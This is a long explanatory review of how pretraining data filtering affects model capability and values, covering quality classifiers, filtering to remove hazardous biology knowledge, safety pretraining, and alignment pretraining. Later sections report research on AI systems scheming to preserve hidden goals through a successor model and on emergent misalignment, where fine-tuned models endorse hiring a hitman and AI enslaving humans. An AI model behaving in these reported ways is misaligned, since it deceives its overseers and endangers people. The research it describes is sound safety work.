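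The model trained on filtered text outscored the one trained on reference text, 53.8% to 50.1%, but this also looks like narrowing. The reference text was itself the top 20% of the crawl, and the filtered text was the top 1% of a second ranking. If the top 20% was already mostly free of junk, the extra gain came from choosing among decent pages.

Yet models trained on pages with middling scores predicted the top-scoring 5% of pages better than models trained on that 5% did, possibly because the middling pages were more varied. The researchers recommend using filters to remove bad text at scale rather than to pick out a small "golden" subset. In an appendix, they report no clear trend between computing power and the best cutoff after accounting for noise, although the appendix's heading states that there is one.

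### Training on the whole crawl

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a 2026 Stanford paper, tests the extreme case of no filter. The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "and" | 50.4% |
| Limits on repeated lines and phrases | 45.3% |
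| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb's rules, which include the three above | 13% |
| DCLM's full pipeline, with deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the text as many times as gave the best result. They then measured prediction error on C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of machine-written texts.

The smallest model always did better with most of the filters than with the raw text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the raw text than with any of the five filtered versions. That is surprising, because the raw sample is mostly non-English, and at least two of the three test sets are filtered English text. Results on ordinary benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

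The filtered versions were at a disadvantage because filtering left so little text. DCLM's pipeline reduced the sample to about 14 million tokens, very little for a model with a billion parameters. When the researchers increased that version to 100 million tokens, the raw text still performed better with a large enough model and enough training.

The researchers also added artificial junk, either random strings of made-up words or extra web pages with their words shuffled. The shuffled pages amounted to as much as eight times the original sample. Both kinds of junk hurt small models, but the harm shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, models trained with shuffled pages outperformed the model trained without them, except at the largest amount. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", so a model can learn something from it.

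Models trained on shuffled pages were no better, and perhaps slightly worse, at predicting the first word of a normal document, because there is no earlier text to show which kind of document it is. After a few words, a large model can distinguish the two kinds and treat them differently. The same might hold for dialects and registers, though the paper did not test this. If it does, informal text would do little harm to a large model's formal writing.

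Training on unfiltered text takes a great deal of computation to outperform training on filtered text. A billion-parameter model trained on the raw text needed about one pass on the 670-million-token sample to overtake a model trained on text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules, three passes on 2 billion tokens and ten on 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. The paper extrapolates to the full archive of 240 trillion tokens and estimates that raw text would overtake filtered text near $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times its estimate for the largest training runs so far. The extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in the amount of text, so the true figure could be very different.

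### When a filter changes the answer

The paper also describes a kind of filtering that should help a model of any size. In its simplified theory, a large model answers a question by weighing up the relevant training text, so the probability of an answer equals the share of that text which supports it. Suppose a share $p$ supports one answer, and a filter keeps a fraction $r_1$ of that text and a fraction $r_2$ of the rest. The model's new probability for the answer is

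$$p'=\frac{p\,r_1}{p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_2}.$$

If 60% of the text gives the right answer, and the filter keeps 10% of the text that is right but only 5% of the text that is wrong, then 75% of the remaining text gives the right answer. The filter helps because it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

The same arithmetic applies when the answers are positions on a disputed question. If a filter keeps 10% of the pages on one side and 5% of those on the other, the share of the model's answers that take the first side rises from 60% to 75%, which is a change in its values. Even a strict filter would leave the model's balance unchanged if it kept both sides at the same rate.

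Filtering out pages that contradict the correct answers may do little to improve a model's knowledge of exam facts, because few relevant pages contradict them. The researchers searched Common Crawl for pages relevant to certain MMLU questions and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. For world religions, the averages were 5.89 and 0.

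### Repeating the best tenth

A developer who filters strictly may run out of text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reusing the filtered text makes up for this. One model made ten passes over DCLM's corpus, which is the top 10% of a RefinedWeb corpus as ranked by DCLM's classifier. The other made one pass over the full RefinedWeb corpus, so both models read the same number of tokens.

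The repeated text outperformed the looser corpus at every amount of computation tested, provided weight decay was increased. Weight decay is a setting that pulls a model's internal numbers toward zero and makes it harder for the model to memorize the training text. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on 252 billion tokens. On DCLM's average over 22 tasks, ten passes scored 48.9 with the usual weight decay and 52.3 with twice as much. A single pass over fresh text of the same quality scored 55.0, so repetition lowered the score, but by less than switching to the looser corpus did.

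Repeating a strictly filtered corpus doesn't always produce a better model than training on a looser one. With the usual weight decay and too little unique text, models trained on the repeated corpus did worse. Fang and colleagues also expect that a developer with far more computation than text would do better to repeat the looser corpus a few times.

Fang and colleagues also varied how often single documents appear, and found that pages with many copies in DCLM's corpus tend to be good training text. They kept one copy of each page that had at least seven, which removed over 96% of the documents. A model trained on the rest scored 45.8, compared with 44.4 for one trained on a random sample of the corpus, though it did slightly worse on MMLU. A rule like this would probably remove most posts from a small community, because few other sites copy them. Fang and colleagues warn that resampling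 can add to bias, but they did not measure whose pages it favors.

### How far the two results conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each paper holds fixed. Fang and colleagues gave both models the same amount of training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compares the best result each corpus can produce, however much compute that takes. Filtered data can give better results when training is limited and still give worse results when it isn't.

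The amount of text per parameter also differs. In Fang and colleagues' largest experiment, the strictly filtered corpus still had two unique tokens per parameter. In the Stanford experiment with a billion parameters and the smallest sample, DCLM's pipeline left about one token for every 70 parameters. Unsurprisingly, ten passes were enough in the first case, while no number of passes was enough in the second.

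Fang and colleagues also started from filtered text. By the Stanford paper's count, RefinedWeb's rules had already removed 87% of the crawl from the "loose" side of their comparison. Their result therefore supports adding a quality classifier after the rules, but it is not evidence for the rules themselves.

The two teams still disagree about how soon the limit matters. Fang and colleagues conclude that filtering will stay important as models grow, while the Stanford researchers expect that with enough computation, training without a filter will work best. The largest run in Fang and colleagues' paper used about $2\times10^{22}$ operations, some 50 million times fewer than the projected crossover, and neither team has evidence from the range in between. For current models, the evidence suggests that strict filtering saves a lot of computation and that most of the text it removes would not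 harm a large model.

If so, a developer can restore a small group's text without giving up the filter. The dialect program used by Deas and colleagues labeled 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 as African American Language. If a developer reserved that share of the training budget for such text and the model learned nothing useful from it, the developer would lose only 0.18% of the budget, far less than a good filter saves. This assumes that the restored text does not harm the model, which the experiments with junk text support for larger models but not for the smallest. It also assumes that someone can find the genuine text, which the dialect program does poorly.

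### Capability according to which tests?

All these results depend on how researchers measure capability. Xie (2024), in *What is data quality?*, argues that quality is a measure of how well a given model, trained with a given method on data from a given source, performs on the relevant tasks. In Xie's view, it isn't a property of a document or even of a dataset.

Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (*No Filter*, 2024) show how much the choice of tasks can change the verdict. They trained models to match images with captions, using 10 billion image-caption pairs for each model. They trained one set only on pairs with English captions, a common restriction, and another on pairs from the whole web, with non-English captions translated into English. The table gives averages, in percent, over three models of each kind.

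| Test | English only | Whole web, translated |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, naming objects | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 59.3 | 54.0 |
| COCO, finding the image for a caption | 42.9 | 37.8 |
| Dollar Street, household items from 63 countries | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| Google Landmarks, from 84 countries | 43.8 | 49.5 |
| GeoDE, objects from six world regions | 91.8 | 92.8 |
| MaRVL, concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3 | 70.0 |

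All seven differences are statistically significant. The English filter improves the model on ImageNet and COCO, which consist mostly of Western images, and makes it worse on the other four tests. One English-only model labeled the Milad Tower in Tehran as Toronto's CN Tower.

The English-only filter also widened the gap in recognition between items from rich and poor households. On Dollar Street, the English-only models recognized 62.4% of items in the highest-income homes and 29.9% in the lowest-income ones, a gap of 32.5 points. The gap was 27.4 points for models trained on the whole web.

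A developer who follows the performance view will adopt the English filter if they test on ImageNet and reject it if they test on landmarks. They can do either without expressing any opinion about Iran or poor households, because the benchmark already determines whose pictures count. Choosing a benchmark is therefore a value judgment, even if every later step is measurement.

The conflict between the tests is partly avoidable. Pouget and colleagues trained a model on the whole web, then switched to English captions for the last sixth of training. It scored 70.3% on ImageNet, level with the English-only models, and 45.9% on landmarks, about two points above them. But the switch to English also lost more than half of the landmark gain from whole-web training. Starting with English and finishing with the whole web worked less well, with scores about two points lower on ImageNet.

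*No Filter* is mainly about a language restriction. With an added quality filter that removed about 60% of the pairs, the whole-web model still did better than the language-restricted model on Dollar Street and landmarks, and worse on ImageNet and COCO. Both models used the filter, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

Wang and colleagues tested repetition in image training by comparing one pass over 100 billion unfiltered pairs with ten passes over a random tenth of them. For their largest model, the results on Western-centered benchmarks were statistically indistinguishable. But a smaller model correctly identified where Dollar Street photographs came from 41.7% of the time after training on the full set, and 35.9% after training repeatedly on the tenth. The usual benchmarks missed this loss because they rarely test uncommon material. Fang and colleagues might have missed a similar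 loss in text with their 22 tasks, and they acknowledge that filtering may remove knowledge that no evaluation measures.

Wang and colleagues also increased the share of seven rare languages, each between 0.001% and 0.267% of the data, to 1% each. The model improved on those languages and on tests of cultural diversity, and its performance on common languages changed little. This is similar to the restoration suggested above for African American Language, but it involved images and whole languages rather than a dialect.

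### Setting the threshold separately for each topic

For text, developers can also keep the quality filter but compare pages only with others of the same topic and format. They can do this with WebOrganizer, a tool that Wettig and colleagues built to sort pages by topic and format. A developer decides how much text to take from each combination of the two, then fills each quota with the highest-scoring pages in that combination. The minimum score for inclusion therefore varies between combinations.

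To choose the quotas, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixes of topics, did the same for formats, and predicted which mix would do best on MMLU and HellaSwag. Adding these quotas to FineWeb-Edu's filter raised accuracy on HellaSwag from 56.0% to 62.5% and on PIQA from 69.9% to 73.3%, while MMLU stayed at about 34%. So the filter could add school knowledge without weakening the model's everyday common sense. The earlier loss came from letting the filter set the mix of topics and formats as well as choose the pages.

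A developer could also set the quotas to match the web, or to protect subjects that a particular community writes about. The Allen Institute's separate rankings for 24 topics in Dolma 3, Olmo 3's main corpus, work on the same principle. Wettig and colleagues optimized their quotas for two benchmarks, so their gains don't show how quotas chosen for fairness would affect performance.

An invented example shows what separate thresholds for each topic can fix. Suppose a crawl has 10,000 pages, half about science and half about hobbies. Group A writes 80% of the science pages and Group B writes 80% of the hobby pages. On average, the filter scores science pages one point higher than hobby pages, and within each topic it scores Group B's pages half a point lower than Group A's, perhaps because of their dialect. Each group's scores within a topic follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of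 one point. The developer wants to keep 1,000 pages, either by applying one threshold to all pages or by taking the top 500 from each topic.

| Pages | Number | Average score | Kept with one threshold | Kept with a threshold per topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Group A | 4,000 | 1.0 | 830 (20.8%) | 456 (11.4%) |
| Science, Group B | 1,000 | 0.5 | 94 (9.4%) | 44 (4.4%) |
| Hobbies, Group A | 1,000 | 0.0 | 35 (3.5%) | 182 (18.2%) |
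| Hobbies, Group B | 4,000 | −0.5 | 41 (1.0%) | 318 (8.0%) |
| All of Group A | 5,000 | | 865 (17.3%) | 638 (12.8%) |
| All of Group B | 5,000 | | 135 (2.7%) | 362 (7.2%) |

A page by Group A is 6.4 times as likely to survive as a page by Group B with one threshold, and 1.8 times as likely with separate thresholds. Using separate thresholds also raises Group B's share of the final corpus from 14% to 36%. Most of the original gap came from what the groups write about.

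The half-point penalty is still there. Within science, Group A's pages survive 2.6 times as often as Group B's, and within hobbies 2.3 times as often. The overall ratio is lower, at 1.8, because most of Group B's pages are about hobbies, and hobby pages now survive more often than science pages in both groups. Someone who checked only the totals would underestimate how much the filter still favors Group A's way of writing.

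Sorting by format as well would help if Group B scores lower because it posts on forums, but not if the cause is spelling or grammar. To remove a penalty caused by spelling or grammar, a developer would need to label pages by dialect or use a classifier that ignores dialect. Before doing either, it would be worth training models to test whether Group B's pages contribute less to capability. If they contribute as much, the penalty is an error in the score, and correcting it does not reduce capability.

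The separate thresholds in this example are 2.2 for science and 0.9 for hobbies. If the scores are accurate, the developer therefore rejects many science pages that are of higher quality than most of the hobby pages it keeps. Whether that hurts the model again depends on the tests. In work on image and text data, *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping a broad range of examples gave better results across tasks than filtering aggressively by quality ratings, although the data had already been cleaned.

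### English criteria in a hundred languages

Developers of multilingual models face the same choice between one threshold and many. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, had a language model translate about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English. They scored the translations with FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers, then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text. For pretraining, they kept the top 10% of pages in each language.

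The adapted classifier gave lower scores to text in languages missing from its training, even when it could still distinguish encyclopedia-like text from ordinary web pages. A single threshold would have excluded more text in those languages because the classifier had not been trained on them. Taking the top 10% of each language keeps the languages in proportion, whatever their average scores.

The adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier raised capability without an obvious loss of cultural knowledge. Billion-parameter models trained on text it selected averaged 41.4% over nine benchmarks, compared with 38.5% for models trained on text filtered only by hand-written rules. Accuracy on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, rose from 28.2% to 29.1%. On a test of cultural knowledge, a larger model trained with the classifier scored 61.6%, about the same as one trained with a filter developed from multilingual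 examples (61.4%). The score was 59.3% when the classifier had learned only from English pages.

These comparisons mostly test whether the adaptation adds bias, and Sabolčec and colleagues say that their conclusion holds only if the English classifier is unbiased. They call FineWeb-Edu's prompt "culture-neutral", but it favors school subjects and a textbook style. A separate cutoff guarantees Swahili its share of the corpus, but the Swahili pages that fill it still have to match an American-made idea of a useful page. The cultural test also lacks a model trained on text selected without a quality classifier, so it can't detect cultural knowledge that both the classifier and its multilingual alternative removed.

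## Removing documents to shape values while measuring capability

The filters described so far were mostly designed to select better text, and their effects on values were by-products. Some researchers instead remove, rewrite or label documents to change what a model knows or how it behaves, then measure how much capability the model loses. If values and capability are separable, the loss should be small.

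### Deleting bad text or labelling it

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared five ways of building human preferences into pretraining. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, with three separate goals: avoiding offensive text, not revealing personal information, and writing Python code that follows the language's style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code, and each method used the ratings differently:

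- Filtering deletes documents with a low average rating and repeats the others to make up the difference.
- Conditional training deletes nothing. It puts a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before every sentence, and the finished model starts writing from the "good" marker.
- Unlikelihood training teaches the model to give the words of bad sentences a low probability.
- Reward-weighted regression gives more weight to sentences with better ratings.
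- Advantage-weighted regression gives more weight to sentences that rate better than the model expected.

Conditional training offered the best overall trade-off. It cut the average toxicity of generated text from 0.0141 for an ordinary model to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. The conditionally trained model was also slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage.

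Filtering came first or second at reducing the unwanted behavior on all three goals, but even within this study, its effect on capability depended on the test. For personal information and code style, it reduced capability more than any other method when capability was measured by how closely a model's predictions matched GPT-3's, a measure that favors models trained the way GPT-3 was. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, filtering was the only one of the five methods to match ordinary training when models had 100 attempts at each problem.

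Labelling was also more precise than filtering. If a page contains nine harmless sentences and one insult, filtering has to keep or remove the whole page, while conditional training marks only the insult as bad. Korbak and colleagues found that markers worked much better on sentences than on whole documents, so some of the benefit probably came from this precision rather than from keeping bad text.

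They also tested whether developers could wait until later in training to introduce the ratings. Models that learned from the ratings throughout training revealed less personal information (a score of 0.0013) than models that used them only in the second half (0.0018) or the last tenth (0.0023). These models are tiny by current standards, but later studies also examine timing.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

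For *Deep Ignorance*, researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on biology that could help someone build a weapon. They filtered the data in two stages:

1. A large model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the dangerous topics. A program let through any training document with fewer than two of these terms, which was over 90% of them.
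2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labeled by experts, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version of the filter didn't use the classifier and removed every document flagged by the word list, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in the final stage. All the models were still trained on 550 billion tokens.

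On questions about dangerous biology, the strictly filtered model did no better than chance when it had to judge each answer separately. The filtered models also resisted further training on 300 million tokens of text about the removed topics, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards could withstand. The researchers saw no drop in scores on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading.

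Filtered models had lost the facts needed to answer the dangerous questions, but they could still answer them if the prompt included a passage with the answer.

Anthropic ran a similar study of text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models that differed only in the filter, with the same number of documents in each training set. Accuracy on questions about dangerous topics fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of what the model knew beyond chance:

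$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33.$$

Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly. The result is encouraging, but the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance on weapons knowledge, so the study can't show whether the same filter would work on a model that scored much higher.

A more accurate classifier did not always make a better filter. The most accurate one in the study sorted almost all the test documents correctly, with an F1 of 0.96. But when the researchers added it as a second check on a classifier that needed less compute, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents, which language models wrote. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise concludes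 that filtering can work but may be sensitive to such details.

### Neighbouring subjects

The capabilities most at risk are those closest to the deleted topic. Chen and colleagues found that a stricter threshold mainly hurt chemistry and biology.

Rathi and Radford (2026) studied this trade-off in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, and either deleted whole documents or removed only the medical words and phrases inside them.

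They measure the effect as a "slowdown", which is the computation a filtered model used divided by what an unfiltered model would have needed to predict medical text equally well. This is the inverse of Reflection's compute efficiency. For the largest models, deleting documents gave a slowdown of about 30, and removing words and phrases gave a slowdown of over 7,000.

The slowdown grew with model size, which is some evidence that removing knowledge will keep working on larger models, though 1.8 billion parameters is still small. Accuracy held up in other sciences and the humanities but fell slightly in biology. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing words and phrases harmed biology less than deleting whole documents, because a page about farming that mentions one disease could stay in the corpus.

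Small losses of this kind are easy to miss. *Deep Ignorance* checks harmless biology with two topics from MMLU, which have about 450 questions between them. For a model that answers half of them correctly, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{450}}\approx 2.4\%.$$

A real loss of two or three points in biology could therefore look like chance.

Developers may eventually not need to delete knowledge that has both harmless and dangerous uses. In July 2026 Anthropic described a method that confines such knowledge to separate modules of a model, which a developer can switch on or off.

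### Facts and behavior

These studies separate one capability from another. A developer may remove weapons knowledge for moral reasons, but knowing how to modify a virus is a capability, and a model that lacks it might still try to help an attacker. Removing facts successfully is therefore only indirect evidence about whether values and capability can be separated.

*Deep Ignorance* suggests why the two cases might differ. Precise facts come from a small share of documents, so deleting those documents prevents the model from learning the facts. Being rude or complying with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so there may be no small set of documents to delete. A model may even need examples of bad behavior to learn to avoid it, as Li and colleagues suggested after adding toxic text. *Deep Ignorance* presents its explanation as speculation, formed after the results were known, and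 other experiments would have to test it.

Removing facts can also affect how easily a developer can teach a model a behavior later. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model whose training data had medical words and phrases removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals.

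Rathi and Radford think the second model had simply learned to refuse when a question contained unfamiliar words. This works for blocking a whole subject, but it would work less well for allowing questions on neurology while refusing those on infectious disease, because the filtered models were worse at telling those two fields apart.

### Filtering, rewriting and labelling together

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to change behavior. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and used it to train models with 1.7 billion parameters, adding one change at a time:

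1. They kept only documents with a score of 0.
2. They had a language model rewrite documents scoring 1 to 3 so that the text explained what was harmful about its subject.
3. They turned documents scoring 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant politely refuses a harmful request.
4. They turned those conversations into articles with a moral lesson.
5. They inserted a warning marker at random points in unsafe text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure can then avoid continuations that are likely to lead to the marker.

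All the models then had the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and they all refused nearly every harmful request in the tests. Differences appeared only after the researchers trained the models a little further on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this further training.

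| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 38.8% |
| Safest documents only | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus warning markers | 8.4% |

Deleting all the unsafe text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model had never seen harmful requests or ideas and so hadn't learned how to respond to them. But the safest documents are also less varied than the full mix, which could have had the same effect. Comparing this model with one trained on a random subset of the same size would separate these explanations.

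*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Base models were least safe when they saw only safe data throughout, and safest when measures like these started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. But when the models were run with a search procedure that avoids the warning marker, starting at the beginning worked best. So the best time to start depends on how the developer will run the finished model.

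Models trained on the full set of changes did about as well as the ordinary model on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Maini and colleagues warn that using only safe documents risks a significant loss of facts. Rewriting is supposed to preserve those facts, but one of their examples shows how it might fail. The original page describes a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about such a picture and the parent explains that racism is wrong. The part printed in the paper mentions neither the city nor the year. Losing details like these would hardly change a model's scores on the nine general benchmarks.

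### Changing how AI systems are portrayed

The web contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on these texts makes it more likely to act that way. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text. For the second, they used a word list to filter out most discussion of AI and of malicious non-human characters, which removed 9.3% of documents in the main stage of training. They trained the other two on the unfiltered text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and scenes from novels. These documents show an AI in a difficult situation behaving badly in one set and well in the other.

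The tests had 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, for instance building a successor that is loyal to its developers or one that secretly keeps the model's own goals. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of them from articles and podcasts on AI safety and the rest from textbooks. The researchers based the artificial documents only on the scenarios from articles and podcasts, so the textbook scenarios test whether the effect carries over to new situations. The next table shows how often the base models chose the bad action.

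| Pretraining data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing documents changed the model's choices, but adding good examples changed them much more. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the filtered model had rarely seen an AI face such choices. The added artificial stories often show an AI considering the harmful option and rejecting it.

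The low score on textbook scenarios makes it unlikely that the model merely memorized answers. Still, one model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and picking the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. The researchers acknowledge that their models are too weak for more realistic tests.

Post-training reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the model trained with good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on extra stories of badly behaved AI ended up behaving better than the unfiltered one. As with toxic text, some exposure to bad behavior during training may have made that behavior easier to remove later.

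The good examples also worked when they were added late. Without the added instruction, the post-trained model chose badly 13.2% of the time if it had been trained on the examples throughout pretraining, and 15.2% if they appeared only in a short extra stage at the end, which used about a tenth as many tokens of them.

### What an average benchmark score leaves out

Tice and colleagues call the loss in capability minimal because the average score across seven benchmarks fell by at most 4 percentage points. Scores on some individual benchmarks changed more. The table gives results after post-training, in percent, for some of the models.

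| Benchmark | Unfiltered | AI discussion removed | Good examples throughout | Good examples at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 53 | 53 | 51 | 47 |
| ARC Easy, school science | 85 | 83 | 74 | 83 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 35 | 35 | 30 | 36 |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 66 | 65 | 55 | 63 |
| Average of all seven | 49 | 48 | 45 | 47 |

PIQA offers two answers to each question, so guessing gives 50%. The unfiltered model scored 16 points above chance, while the model trained on good examples throughout scored only 5 points above, a loss of about two-thirds of the measurable ability.

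It isn't clear that the moral content of the documents caused this. The model's scores fell on PIQA and ARC when the examples came throughout training, but mostly on MMLU when they came at the end. If better values made a model worse at a particular skill, the same benchmarks would probably have fallen both times. Tice and colleagues trained one model of each kind, so chance may explain some of the differences. Any artificial text might also have lowered the scores, because other researchers had already tuned the original corpus to do well on several of these benchmarks. Adding the same amount of artificial text about a neutral subject, such as gardening, would show how much of the loss has to do with values.

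The model trained without discussion of AI chose the bad action less often and lost only about one point on average across the seven benchmarks, with five of them within a point of the original. This is fairly good evidence that developers can change some behavior by removing documents without losing much capability. But none of the benchmarks tests knowledge of AI, the capability closest to the deleted text. A developer who wanted a model to help with AI research would need to measure that too.

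*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists how filtering one subject affects capabilities in another as an open question. A 6.9-billion-parameter model solves only about a third of school mathematics problems, so testing it can't show whether the same filtering would damage the advanced research and programming that current models do.

### Could post-training have produced the same values?

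A developer would have little reason to change the pretraining data if changing only the post-training could produce the same behavior. In both *Safety Pretraining* and *Alignment Pretraining*, models with identical post-training behaved differently because their pretraining data differed. This shows that pretraining data can matter, but better post-training might still have closed the gap. For instance, the safety examples used for post-training in *Alignment Pretraining* mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, while the tests concerned deception and the pursuit of power, so examples closer to the tests might have had more effect.

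Later experiments mostly add documents during midtraining, the stage between the bulk of pretraining and post-training. In one 2026 study, Anthropic researchers trained a model on 41 million tokens of documents explaining how it should behave, then on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples of good behavior. For every number of examples tested, the documents and examples together reduced harmful actions more than the examples alone, so adding examples within that range didn't make the documents redundant.

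*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes the other results as mixed. It reports that Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, improved Claude's behavior on tasks unlike those in its training, and that some of the improvement survived reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. It also reports that the effects in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a follow-up to Tice and colleagues' work, tended to disappear when models learned to reason step by step, and that more realistic tests showed no clear improvement.

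Baines and colleagues then tested how easily post-training can override values learned from documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. Some models trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others trained on documents about dispatchers who minimize cost. The models then trained on 8,192 sample assignments in which both principles lead to the same choice. Finally, the largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, was tested on cases where the principles conflict. It followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had trained on the cost documents.

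Replacing 164 of the sample assignments, or 2%, with ones that favored cost over the charter reduced the charter model's rate from 90% to 13%. The drop is less surprising because those 164 were the only assignments that showed which principle mattered. Still, it means that a small flaw in post-training data can undo a value that a developer used hundreds of millions of tokens to train.

The documents helped more with clauses that post-training did not cover. The researchers trained models on assignments that demonstrated five of the charter's clauses and left out two. The largest model followed the two missing clauses 53% of the time if it had been trained on the documents and 19% if it had not. A smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

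Asking these models about their values was a poor way to predict what they would do. After the 164 conflicting assignments, the charter model now usually chose the cheaper crew, but it still knew the rules and said it preferred them to profit about as often as before.

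## Values learned from flawed or low-quality training data

In the experiments in the last section, researchers chose documents for what they teach about good and bad behavior. Quality filters remove text for flaws such as buggy code, wrong advice or crude writing. If training on such text also changed a model's values, a quality filter would shape those values even while treating every group and viewpoint alike.

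### Insecure code and harmful answers

The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, discovered in 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment and several later ones in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving the finished model a short extra round of training on a narrow set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant replied with code that contained a security hole, and neither mentioned security.

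After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used GPT-4o to score how well each answer fit human values from 0 to 100, dropped incoherent answers, and counted any score below 30 as misaligned. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Some of the misaligned answers recommended hiring a hitman or declared that AI should enslave humans.

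The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model, and close to zero for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. An experiment on small models could therefore miss the effect. The researchers picked the eight questions to draw out bad answers, so these rates don't show how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

### The same code on request

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and those models did not become broadly misaligned. In a more informative control, they kept the insecure code but changed the user's requests to ask for it, for example for educational purposes. This largely eliminated the broad misalignment.

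The code is equally defective in both versions, so a filter that scored only the code would treat them alike. But the assistant is being helpful when it supplies a flaw on request, and looks malicious when it hides one in an unsuspecting user's code. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's perceived intent, not just the content of the messages, causes the change. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* calls this the best current explanation.

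In the discussion of an online post, *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, commenters put the idea in terms of probability. They picture a model as a mixture of characters, and fine-tuning as evidence $D$ about which one is writing:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid D)}{P(\text{helpful}\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid\text{malicious})}{P(D\mid\text{helpful})}\times\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})}.$$

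Suppose the odds that an assistant is malicious rather than helpful start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as a helpful one to insert a security hole that nobody asked for. Three such examples make the odds even. If the user asked for the hole, both assistants are equally likely to supply it, so no number of examples changes the odds. Real training doesn't follow this calculation exactly, and the calculation leaves out an assistant that is merely incompetent. But it shows how the effect of the same bad code on a model's behavior can depend on whether the user asked for it.

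### Bad advice, toilet humor and swearing

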